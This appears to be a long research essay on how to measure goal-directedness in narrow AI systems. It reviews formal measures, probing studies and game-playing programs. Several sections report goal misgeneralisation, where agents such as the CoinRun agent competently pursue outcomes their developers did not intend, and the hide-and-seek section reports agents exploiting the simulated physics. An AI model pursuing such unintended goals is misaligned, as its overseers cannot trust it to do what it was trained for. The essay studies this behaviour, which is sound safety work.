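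The test measures whether the value of an outcome to a system can change while its skill at reaching that outcome stays the same. This is narrower than the ability to steer towards a target. A thermostat passes trivially, because it stops heating if the room is already warm or someone turns the dial down. A guided missile, the standard example of a goal-seeking machine, fails unless its builders included a way to call it off. Without one, it will fly into the aircraft even if a ceasefire has begun, so its behaviour looks more habitual than the thermostat's.

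For game-playing systems, the nearest equivalent is to change what counts as winning. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two hypothetical perfect players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and searches for the best move, and the other looks up each move in a table. They play identically until someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses. The first player then adapts at once, while the second keeps making rows of three.

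A devaluation test checks whether an agent stops pursuing an outcome that has lost its value. A chess network would probably fail. If checkmate suddenly counted as a loss, the network would keep delivering it, because nothing in its input describes the rules. A chess program that combines the network with search might do better, since a programmer could reverse the value that the search gives to checkmate, but the network's evaluations would still favour the old kind of winning position. Failing the test would not show that the network has no goal, because a grandmaster who had not heard about the new rule would also keep giving checkmate. When a mouse is tested with food, its body registers that it has had enough, and the test is not very informative for a network without some equivalent input. Some trained agents have one, because they take an instruction about what to aim for as part of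 their input, so they are straightforward to test.

### Two ways to put a number on it

Orseau and colleagues turned the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by a rule that links inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by an outcome that it tries to reach in its environment. Before seeing any behaviour, they give the two descriptions equal odds. They then work out how probable the observed behaviour would be under each, and Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent:

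P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One of the two probabilities is an average over many possible devices, and the other is an average over many possible goals. In the most general version of the method, descriptions that take more bits to write down get less weight, so a long list of special rules adds little to the average unless its predictions are very accurate.

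The test used a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. A device could react only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ rules. An agent could have any of the four balloons as its goal, and could make mistakes. The misfit in the table is the negative natural logarithm of the probability of the path, so a lower number means a better fit.

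| Path | Misfit as a device | Misfit as an agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (probability 0.92) |

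For the direct path, the difference of about 6.9 amounts to odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple reactive rule would be unlikely to get there. A system can therefore clearly have a goal even if it is bad at reaching it.

The result for wall-following is less convincing. The triangle could be described as trying to stay near walls, or to avoid hitting them, but the only goals on the list were balloons. In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned to a different one. An agent that had to keep a single goal throughout had a misfit of 92.1, so the device fit the path better, with 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals occasionally, the agent's misfit for the same path fell to 30.3, and it fit much better than the device.

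MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask a slightly different question: how much better can we predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by assuming that it chooses at random? Their measure is maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The calculation begins with a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome according to how well it meets the supposed goal. It then needs a prediction of how a system with that goal would act. A perfect optimiser would be a bad prediction, because a single mistake would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues instead use a family of imperfect optimisers, each of which chooses as randomly as it can while still achieving a certain average utility. For a single decision, such an optimiser picks an action with a probability proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility). At β = 0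 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes nearly certain. The score uses whichever β predicts the real behaviour best:

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [ln p(action) − ln(1/n)]

Here p(action) is the probability that the optimiser gives to the action the system actually took, and n is the number of actions available.

Suppose that a mouse can go left or right, that there is cheese on one side, and that the mouse goes towards the cheese 90% of the time. With a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, the optimiser chooses the cheese with probability 0.9 when β is ln 3, or about 1.10. No other β predicts this mouse better. Random choice would give each direction a probability of 0.5, so the score is:

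0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37

Scores are measured in nats, a unit of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that chooses at random scores 0, and one that always finds the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19 for a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time. A mouse that succeeds 90% of the time gets only a little over half the maximum score, because a 10% failure rate is quite strong evidence that the mouse is not a perfect cheese-seeker.

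The maximum score rises with the number of options and decisions. A single choice among 30 chess moves could score up to ln 30, or 3.4 nats, and a game of 40 such choices could score up to 136 nats. Scores from different tasks are therefore not directly comparable, and a high score may only mean that the task involved more options or decisions.

The measure also ignores the direction of the effect, so a mouse that runs away from the cheese 90% of the time scores 0.37 too. This gives an odd result for Fabre's wasp. Suppose she can either inspect the burrow or pull the cricket in, and the utility is 1 if the cricket ends up inside. As long as Fabre keeps moving the cricket, inspecting always fails, so a wasp that always inspects gets the maximum of 0.69 for each decision, the same as one that always pulls the cricket in. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that such consistent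 failure is unlikely to be an accident, but they also suggest a version that gives a negative score to anything that does worse than chance.

One set of experiments used a four-by-ten grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without the wind blowing it over a cliff. When the researchers made the agent act more randomly, its score for goal-directedness fell towards zero. The score also fell when they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four. The agent still played perfectly, but hitting an easier target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The score stayed high when they instead had a program search for the utility function that best explained the behaviour. The agent always headed for the nearest target squares, so a narrower goal fitted its behaviour better than the one it had trained on.

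The ability to search for an unknown goal would be useful for narrow systems. MacDermott and colleagues mention a recommender that people suspect of influencing users' preferences in some unknown direction. However, the calculation requires running different policies in the system's environment, which for a recommender means experimenting on its users, and it may be intractable for anything large. For chess, it would require knowing how good every move is for players at every level of competence. Xu and Rivera point out in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small grids. Neither measure has yet produced a score for a working chess network, pricing algorithm or recommender.

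### Whether any behaviour fits some goal

An observer can always invent a goal that fits a system's behaviour after the fact. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, point out that a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They also cite a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour. If the reward is always zero, every action is equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Saying that a chess network maximises some reward therefore doesn't distinguish it from any other system.

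One reply is to restrict what a goal can be about. In MacDermott and colleagues' method, the utility function can depend only on the state of the world and not on the system's own actions, which rules out goals such as "make exactly the moves that I make". The zero reward scores 0, because a system that is indifferent to every outcome is no easier to predict than a random one. Orseau and colleagues instead penalise complicated goals. In one version of their method, they had to handicap the agents further, because otherwise almost everything might have looked like an agent.

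A better test, which *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* proposes, is whether a goal predicts what the system will do in situations we have not yet seen. The goal "follow this exact policy" fits past behaviour perfectly but predicts nothing about positions the policy does not cover, while "win the game" makes predictions there that could turn out to be wrong. The essay acknowledges that it has no theory of which goals should count. Still, an invented goal is unlikely to keep predicting correctly after the experimenter adds a wall, moves the target or changes the rules. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score lacks this protection, since it measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in one set of conditions, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores.

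Testing a system in new situations cannot always identify a single goal. A chess network might aim at checkmate, or at positions from which checkmate nearly always follows. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's actions can affect an outcome only through some intermediate state, the system will look at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. This leaves the network's exact goal uncertain, but gives no reason to doubt that its behaviour is goal-directed.

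### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself.

Some counterexamples to MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness exploit its formula. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse that wants cheese behaves like one that wanders at random. If a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, every path is equally good at reaching the black hole. MacDermott and colleagues can answer both examples, because a system scores 0 for any outcome that its choices do not affect. A score of 0 means only that the situation provides no evidence about the system's goals, and the same mouse might score highly in a grid with cheese.

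Their point about detail is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still come if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow? For each goal there is a slightly more specific one that fits the same behaviour, and only further experiments can separate them. Other agents also make goals harder to infer. If two mice compete for the cheese, one that moves away may be bluffing, so working out what each wants requires a model of what each thinks the other will do. The calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This matters for narrow systems such as pricing algorithms, which set prices against rivals that respond to them.

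Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle whether it is goal-directed. Two systems can pursue the same goal by entirely different internal means. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system, as with a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. To illustrate the problem, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier trained on the networks' raw parameters did no better than chance at identifying which task a network had learned.

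The failure in that experiment is weak evidence against represented goals, because it tested only one method on one kind of network. The tasks were sorting points into two groups, which involves no steering toward an outcome. The classifier also took the networks' parameters as input, whereas researchers looking for goals inside a network usually examine its activity while it runs.

Abel and colleagues argue more generally that four conditions for agency each depend on a prior choice, and that these choices together make up a reference frame. The conditions, taken from the philosophical literature, are that an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in light of that goal. For a chess network, one choice is where to draw the boundary. The system receives a reward only if the boundary includes the training program as well as the network. Another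 choice is what counts as adapting. The finished network always gives the same answer to the same position, so we could call it fixed, but we could also call it adaptive because its answer changes with the board.

This argument is sound as far as it goes, but it does not make goals a matter of taste. The speed of a train also depends on a frame of reference, and once we choose the frame, there is a right answer. Likewise, the path that Orseau and colleagues' triangle took was a fact, and so was how poorly each description fit it. The verdict changed because of a decision about which agents to consider. Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, but they also suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain, and by that standard some are plainly better than others. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions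 and keep to suitable settings. Anyone who calls a network goal-directed therefore has to specify the system, the outcome, the range of conditions and the rival explanation.

### Combining behaviour with probes

If an agent moves away from its target, it may not be pursuing the target, or it may be wrong about where the target is. A behavioural test can fail to distinguish the two. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, try to tell these cases apart by using the agent's internal activity to infer how it represents its surroundings. They tested the method on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, so their results concern a general-purpose language model doing a narrow task.

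Arghal and colleagues gave the model grids as text, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, in which it had to reach a goal square. They first compared its moves with the best possible ones and found that it made more mistakes in larger grids and in grids with more walls. They then changed the layout without changing the difficulty, by rotating or reflecting the grids or swapping the start with the goal. These changes made no significant difference to its performance, so the model was not just relying on a preference for certain layouts.

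When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games during its original training. A network trained only on these grids would have had no text from which to learn that association.

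The researchers next used probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity, to classify each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or empty. The better of two probe designs was correct about 70% of the time. Its predictions of walls were imprecise, but its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest grids.

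Arghal and colleagues then judged each move against both the decoded map and the real grid. On average, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal but using an inaccurate internal map.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. About 87% of moves were optimal in the real grid, so it was a better guide to the model's behaviour overall than the decoded map. Some of the mistakes would also be optimal on a slightly wrong map by chance, because in an open grid two of the four possible moves often lead closer to the goal. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit by allowing several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but this makes it easier for a move to count as optimal.

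They also trained probes to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity before it made the first. After the model had reasoned about the problem, the best probe got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy was much lower for longer sequences. At best, a probe got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

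The evidence is weakest on causation. A represented goal has to help determine what the system does, but a probe can find information that the system never uses. To test whether the model used this information, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's choices changed only when they replaced activity in every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. Changing a single layer at the kind of position where the probes had found the map had no effect.

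## Persistence when conditions change

When experimenters change an agent's surroundings after training, its skills sometimes fail to carry over. In other cases, the agent runs, jumps and turns corners as well as before but ends up in the wrong place. Researchers call this second kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended outcome in new conditions even though the training reward was correct.

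### The moved coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent sees only the pixels on the screen. Its only reward is 10 for touching the coin, which ends the attempt. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

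After training the agent, the researchers put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles.

The share of coins collected is a poor guide to whether the agent was pursuing them, because a character running right will hit many coins by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a crude program that switched at random between three kinds of rightward move got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from having learned to avoid monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than an agent would miss an invisible one, so the coin may have attracted it weakly.

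They then trained more agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and doing it in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar effect from a different change. An agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. The original 100,000 levels varied in layout and difficulty, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so that variety did not help the agent learn to seek the coin rather than the right-hand end.

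No standard amount of variety in training stops an agent from relying on the wrong cue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner during training, but the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

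In another maze game, the agent collects keys and uses them to open chests. Each chest takes one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. The test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

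The agent kept collecting keys when they no longer helped it get a reward. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested also picked up unneeded keys, but it could have learned to value them from text about games, which this agent could not have done.

### Seeking the end or moving right

The CoinRun agent may have been trying to reach the end of the level, or it may just have had a habit of moving right. Its behaviour in ordinary levels fits both explanations, and so does its behaviour after it misses the coin. *CoinRun* describes an agent stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it, which is where we would expect to find it in either case.

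Langosco and colleagues distinguished between these readings by making the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should stop there, or come back if it overshot. Their agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

This is good evidence that the agent was not aiming for the wall. It could still have had a goal, because "get as far right as possible" is also an outcome, and an agent pursuing it would go through the wall too. Langosco and colleagues describe "move right" as the objective the agent had learned. Someone who thinks of trained networks as bundles of habits could call the same behaviour a reflex.

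A detour would help to show whether an agent aims to get far to the right or has a habit of moving right. Suppose a cliff blocks the way and the only ladder is some distance back to the left. An agent with the aim should go back for the ladder, while one with the habit should keep pushing against the cliff, like the grid agent whose arrow pointed into a new wall. Langosco and colleagues did not report such a test, and nobody seems to have published one for CoinRun. A failure would be hard to interpret, because an agent with little practice at going left might have the aim but lack the skill. A fair version would include some leftward detours in training and then test the agent on unfamiliar ones.

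The maze agent has already faced something similar. Its mazes have only one route between any two points, so getting to the upper right corner often means going left or down first. An agent that only pressed up and right would get stuck at the first dead end, but this one reached the corner in mazes it had never seen. This is much better evidence of steering towards an outcome than anything in CoinRun. It doesn't show what happens inside such a network, which researchers have since examined.

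Under Langosco and colleagues' formal definition, behaviour counts as goal misgeneralisation only if it fits Orseau and colleagues' description of an agent better than their description of a device. Langosco and colleagues checked this only for paths they had scripted in a 20-by-20 grid. A path that headed for the target's old position had a misfit of 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device. A path that wandered at random unless it crossed a memorised route scored 72 and 69, so it counted as a device. They did not do the calculation for CoinRun, and they note that it quickly becomes intractable in complex environments. CoinRun is the most famous example of goal misgeneralisation, but it may not meet the definition, because "move right, and jump if something is in the way" is the sort of short reactive rule that suits a device.

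### Preferences that training did not specify

Most of these experiments tested one misplaced target at a time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for patterns in how agents respond to many objects they have never had to choose between. They trained 108 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then on a second for just as long. Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 attempts at each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

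Nothing in the training required these choices to be consistent. To find out whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the chance of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores one point more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right for 89.7% of those pairs, compared with the half expected from guessing.

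The agents therefore had fairly orderly preferences among objects that had never earned them a reward. The cause could still be simple, since an agent's choices will be orderly if each shape and colour attracts it with a certain strength. The result is evidence of goal-directed behaviour, because the agents had to find their way to the preferred object through new mazes, but it does not show that they represented a goal.

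Agents that trained on one object and then another continued to value features of the first, even when the second lacked them. When the two objects shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and valued the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. In those cases, reversing the order of training could considerably change an agent's final preferences. What an agent was last rewarded for is therefore not enough to predict what it will pursue. Brown and Young studied only small maze agents, but if commercial systems behave in the same way, a recommender trained first for clicks and later for viewing time could still favour clickbait to some extent.

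It is also hard to guess which feature an agent will follow. In Brown and Young's mazes, shape generally mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite when they trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The outcome is not arbitrary, though, since Brown and Young predicted their agents' preferences quite accurately from their training histories, using a model with only a few variables.

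### Reward and what the agent pursues

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued that reward shapes an agent's policy without becoming the thing the policy pursues, contrary to the common assumption that an agent trained with reward ends up wanting reward. The argument covers model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not use a model of the environment. Langosco and colleagues and Brown and Young each trained their agents with one of these methods.

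In such methods, the basic update after each action is:

change in parameters ∝ δ × ∇ log π(action | situation)

Here π is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took, and ∇ log π is the direction that would make this action more likely in the same situation. δ is how much better things turned out than expected. Reward enters only through δ, which determines whether the action becomes more or less likely, and by how much. When the CoinRun agent touched the coin, the update made it more likely to run and jump to the right in scenes like those it had just passed through. The update did not record that the reward came from the coin rather than the wall beside it.

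Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, such an agent would prefer being rewarded for eating pizza to eating the pizza. The CoinRun agent is not a reward optimizer, since it runs past the only object that would earn it a reward.

The training method uses a critic alongside the policy to predict reward, and its predictions were also wrong. The critic estimates the value of each situation, which supplies the expectation in δ. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from CoinRun levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference, even though the reward was for the coin. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but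 the policy kept moving the agent right.

The results from agents trained with a few randomly placed coins suggest that the mismatch between the reward and the learned goal may have come from overly uniform training, and that enough variety would remove it. But *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that random variety is not always enough. The standard approach draws levels at random and maximises the average reward. If only one level in 10,000 separates the coin from the wall, an agent that ignores the coin can still come within about 0.01% of the best possible average.

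The alternative is to minimise worst-case regret, which is the largest gap in any level between the best available reward and the reward the agent gets. An agent that runs past the coin in one kind of level then has high worst-case regret, however rare that kind of level is. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can occur when training comes close to the best average reward, but not when it comes close to the smallest possible worst-case regret. In grid-world experiments, the standard approach produced goal misgeneralisation. Regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the ideal policy. They also cannot use levels that the developers' generator never produces, so developers still have to think of including levels where the coin is moved.

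This reply answers the claim that agents never learn the intended goal, but Turner's claim is about whether they pursue reward itself. Varied training can make an agent pursue the coin wherever it is. That agent would presumably keep collecting coins after the developers stopped rewarding it, just as the grid agent kept walking to its corner, so it would still not be pursuing reward.

It is less clear how far Turner's argument extends beyond policy-gradient methods. The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This is most plausible for systems that search. A chess program that searches future positions for the one with the highest estimated value is using an estimate of reward to choose its move. Systems that keep learning further complicate the argument.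 *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes the state an agent steers towards from the measure of success it learns from. An agent whose training has ended only steers, whereas a person or a recommender retrained every night steers and learns at the same time.

### A network that behaved like a planner

In CoinRun, the right disturbance should reveal whether an agent has a habit or a goal. The two are harder to separate in the two-step task. Psychologists use this task to distinguish habit from planning without devaluing a reward. In the version used by Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and colleagues (2018), each trial begins with a choice between left and right. Going left leads to state 1 with probability 0.8 and state 2 with probability 0.2, and going right reverses these probabilities. One state gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. On each trial, there is a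 2.5% chance that the two reward probabilities swap without warning.

Suppose the agent goes left, happens to arrive in state 2 and gets a reward. A simple model-free learner credits the action that came before the reward, so it becomes more likely to go left again. A planner works out that state 2 is probably the better state at the moment and that going right usually leads there. If state 2 is better, going right earns a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and going left with probability 0.26, so the planner switches to going right.

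Wang and colleagues used a small network with a memory to model the prefrontal cortex in a study of how the brain learns from reward. The network's input on each step included its previous action and reward. They trained it with a model-free method on 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, then froze its parameters and tested it on 300 new episodes, where it behaved like the planner. Because its parameters were frozen, its adjustments during the test came from its own changing activity rather than from the training algorithm.

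A system trained with a model-free method appeared to plan, but *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) had already described two strategies that look like planning on this task without ever evaluating where an action leads.

A table with four rules passes the usual test for planning, which looks at how the last trial affects the next choice. The table chooses left after a reward in state 1 or no reward in state 2, and right after a reward in state 2 or no reward in state 1. But it ignores everything before the last trial.

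The other strategy keeps a running estimate of which state is better. If both states start out equally likely to be better, a reward in state 2 raises the probability that state 2 is better to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 0.9. Allowing for a possible swap before the next trial reduces this to 0.88. A fixed rule then converts the estimate into an action, so the agent goes right if state 2 is probably better. In simulations of a similar version of the task, the planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and a simple model-free learner on 59.4%. The strategy with the running estimate did about as well as the planner.

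When Wang and colleagues first reported the effect in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), they suspected that their network might work something like this, and later research supports them. In *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?* (2022), Ji-An and Mattar trained networks on the same kind of task and compared the networks' choices with several models. Planning and the running estimate both fitted well overall, but only the running estimate matched the networks' choice probabilities from trial to trial, and the match improved with more training. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (2025), Ji-An, Benna and Mattar trained another network and plotted how its preference for each action changed after each kind of trial. The changes resembled the running estimate rather than planning, with small deviations that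 depended on earlier trials.

This behaviour is hard to classify as a habit or a goal. The link from the estimate to the action is fixed, as in a habit. But the estimate tracks a hidden fact about the world, and the network changes course when that fact changes, unlike the CoinRun agent, which did not adjust when the coin moved. By the behavioural definition, the network is goal-directed when the reward moves, but it may not be when the same actions lead somewhere different.

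One can test for this by swapping the transitions, so that going left usually leads to state 2. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes an experiment with mice that included occasional swaps, so that the mice couldn't rely on a fixed link between where they had found rewards and what to do next. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Ji-An and colleagues report testing a network on such a swap after training it without any. A planner would also fail until it had had enough trials to detect the change, so the test would have to measure whether the network recovers.

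Including swaps in training would make the test less informative, because the network could learn to estimate which action leads where and which state is better, then apply a fixed rule to both estimates. With enough such estimates, a fixed rule could give the same answers as planning in every situation that training covered, and researchers could distinguish the two only in an unfamiliar situation.

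## Strategy in game-playing systems

The two-step task gives an agent two choices and no opponent. Chess, Go, poker and the board game Diplomacy are far larger, and other players respond to every move, so it is harder to do well by following a short list of rules. Programs for these games provide the best-known evidence that narrow systems act strategically, meaning they choose actions for their later effects, including effects on what other players do.

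The least demanding mark of strategy is giving up an immediate gain for a later one, which is possible even in a single-player game. The next is modelling an opponent, which means predicting what the opponent will do and choosing a move to suit. The third is concealing information by choosing moves that do not reveal what one knows. The most demanding is misleading, which means giving another player a false expectation and profiting from it. A system can show a more demanding mark without an easier one. For example, the poker program Pluribus conceals its cards but does not adjust to its opponents.

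People wrote part of each of these programs by hand and trained the rest, so signs of strategy in their play do not always come from training.

### Sacrifice and margin in Go and chess

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo in stages. DeepMind first trained a network on 30 million positions from human games to predict the expert's next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. This network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward only at the end of each game. The improved network beat the original in more than 80% of games. A separate value network learned to predict the winner from a given position.

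A hand-written procedure called Monte Carlo tree search combines the networks. It repeatedly follows a line of play from the current position, at each step taking the move with the highest total of:

Q + c × P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the lines already tried through that move, P is the probability a policy network gave the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and c sets the weight of the second term. The search therefore tries the moves the policy network rated most probable early, but drops them if their results are poor. At the end of each line, AlphaGo evaluates the position with the value network and by quickly playing out the rest of the game, then updates the averages. After many lines, it plays the move it tried most often.

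Programmers wrote the look-ahead in this procedure. The networks learned to judge which moves are worth trying and who is ahead, and this judgement is strong even without the search. The improved policy network played Pachi, a Go program that runs 100,000 simulations per move, with no programmed look-ahead. It drew each move at random according to its own probabilities and won 85% of the games. Researchers have used the chess network of Leela Chess Zero to study whether such a network learns some look-ahead of its own.

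AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned without human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a single network that outputs both move probabilities and the expected result. Training adjusts the network to predict the result of each self-play game and to give high probability to the moves that the search preferred. The network thus gradually learns to reproduce the results of the hand-written search, which makes it harder to say which of the two is responsible for a good move.

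AlphaZero is the standard example of a machine that makes sacrifices. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program with a hand-written evaluation function, it won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports that the program examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and that it would give up pieces early in the game for advantages that came much later. The chess grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who analysed thousands of its games, saw in them a "very human sense of consistent purpose".

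AlphaZero receives no reward for capturing pieces, so a sacrifice that people would count as a loss is not one by its own measure. It plays a sacrifice for the same reason as any other move, because the search found good results behind it. The sacrifices still show something about what the network learned. Having more pieces usually goes with winning, so a network that had learned only crude habits would favour keeping them. AlphaZero gives them up in positions where doing so helps, and its search cannot always reach far enough ahead to find the payoff, so the network's estimates must reflect more than a count of the pieces.

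AlphaGo made similar trades. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which it placed six stones in a row on the second line from the edge, which Go players regard as a losing way to play. The stones secured only about four points of territory and strengthened the opponent's position facing the centre. But they also separated two groups of the opponent's stones, and AlphaGo slowly wore down the opponent's advantage from both sides and won.

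How these programs trade the margin of victory against the chance of winning shows more about what they steer towards. Suppose one move gives an 80% chance of winning, probably by 20 points, and another gives a 99% chance of winning by a point or two. With a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the moves are worth 0.60 and 0.98 on average, so AlphaGo should choose the second. A program trained to maximise points would often choose the first. Morandin, Amato and colleagues explain in *SAI* that programs of AlphaGo's type have no information about the score difference, and that when ahead they choose inferior moves and often win by little. In 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Okun, who reported from the match, mentions that professional players think AlphaGo tends to play slowly when ahead.

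Some of the slack moves that AlphaGo plays when ahead protect its lead by avoiding complications, which is good strategy. Others have no such benefit. When every reasonable move is nearly certain to win, five extra points barely change the chance of winning, so a program that maximises only that chance may give them up. This would be a mistake if AlphaGo were trying to gain territory, but it is expected if AlphaGo is trying to win. The slack moves are therefore good behavioural evidence that AlphaGo steers towards winning rather than towards territory, although the two nearly always go together.

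The same indifference can look much worse when the program is behind. Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, won one of his five games against AlphaGo in 2016. Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, describes how AlphaGo's play in that game collapsed once its chance of winning had dropped. It made threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost points or used up future opportunities. A human player who is behind usually sets problems that the particular opponent might get wrong. AlphaGo had no model of Lee, because its search used its own networks to choose the moves for both sides.

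### Counter-strategies in hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), researchers at OpenAI trained agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward of 1 at each step if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The seekers could not move at the start of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Neither reward depended directly on the boxes or ramps.

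Play went through six phases during training. At first, the agents ran and chased. The hiders then learned to build shelters out of boxes, and the seekers learned to push a ramp against the shelter and climb over. The hiders responded by taking the ramps away or locking them in place before the seekers could move. The seekers then found that they could climb a ramp onto a box and ride the box across the floor to the shelter, which the simulated physics allowed. In the last phase, the hiders locked all the boxes before building.

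The agents chose their moves without search or hand-written tactics. People supplied the boxes, the ramps and the ability to lock objects, but the agents learned how to use them through training. Locking a ramp closely fits the definition of strategy because it has no immediate benefit to the hiders and helps them only by preventing the seekers from using the ramp later.

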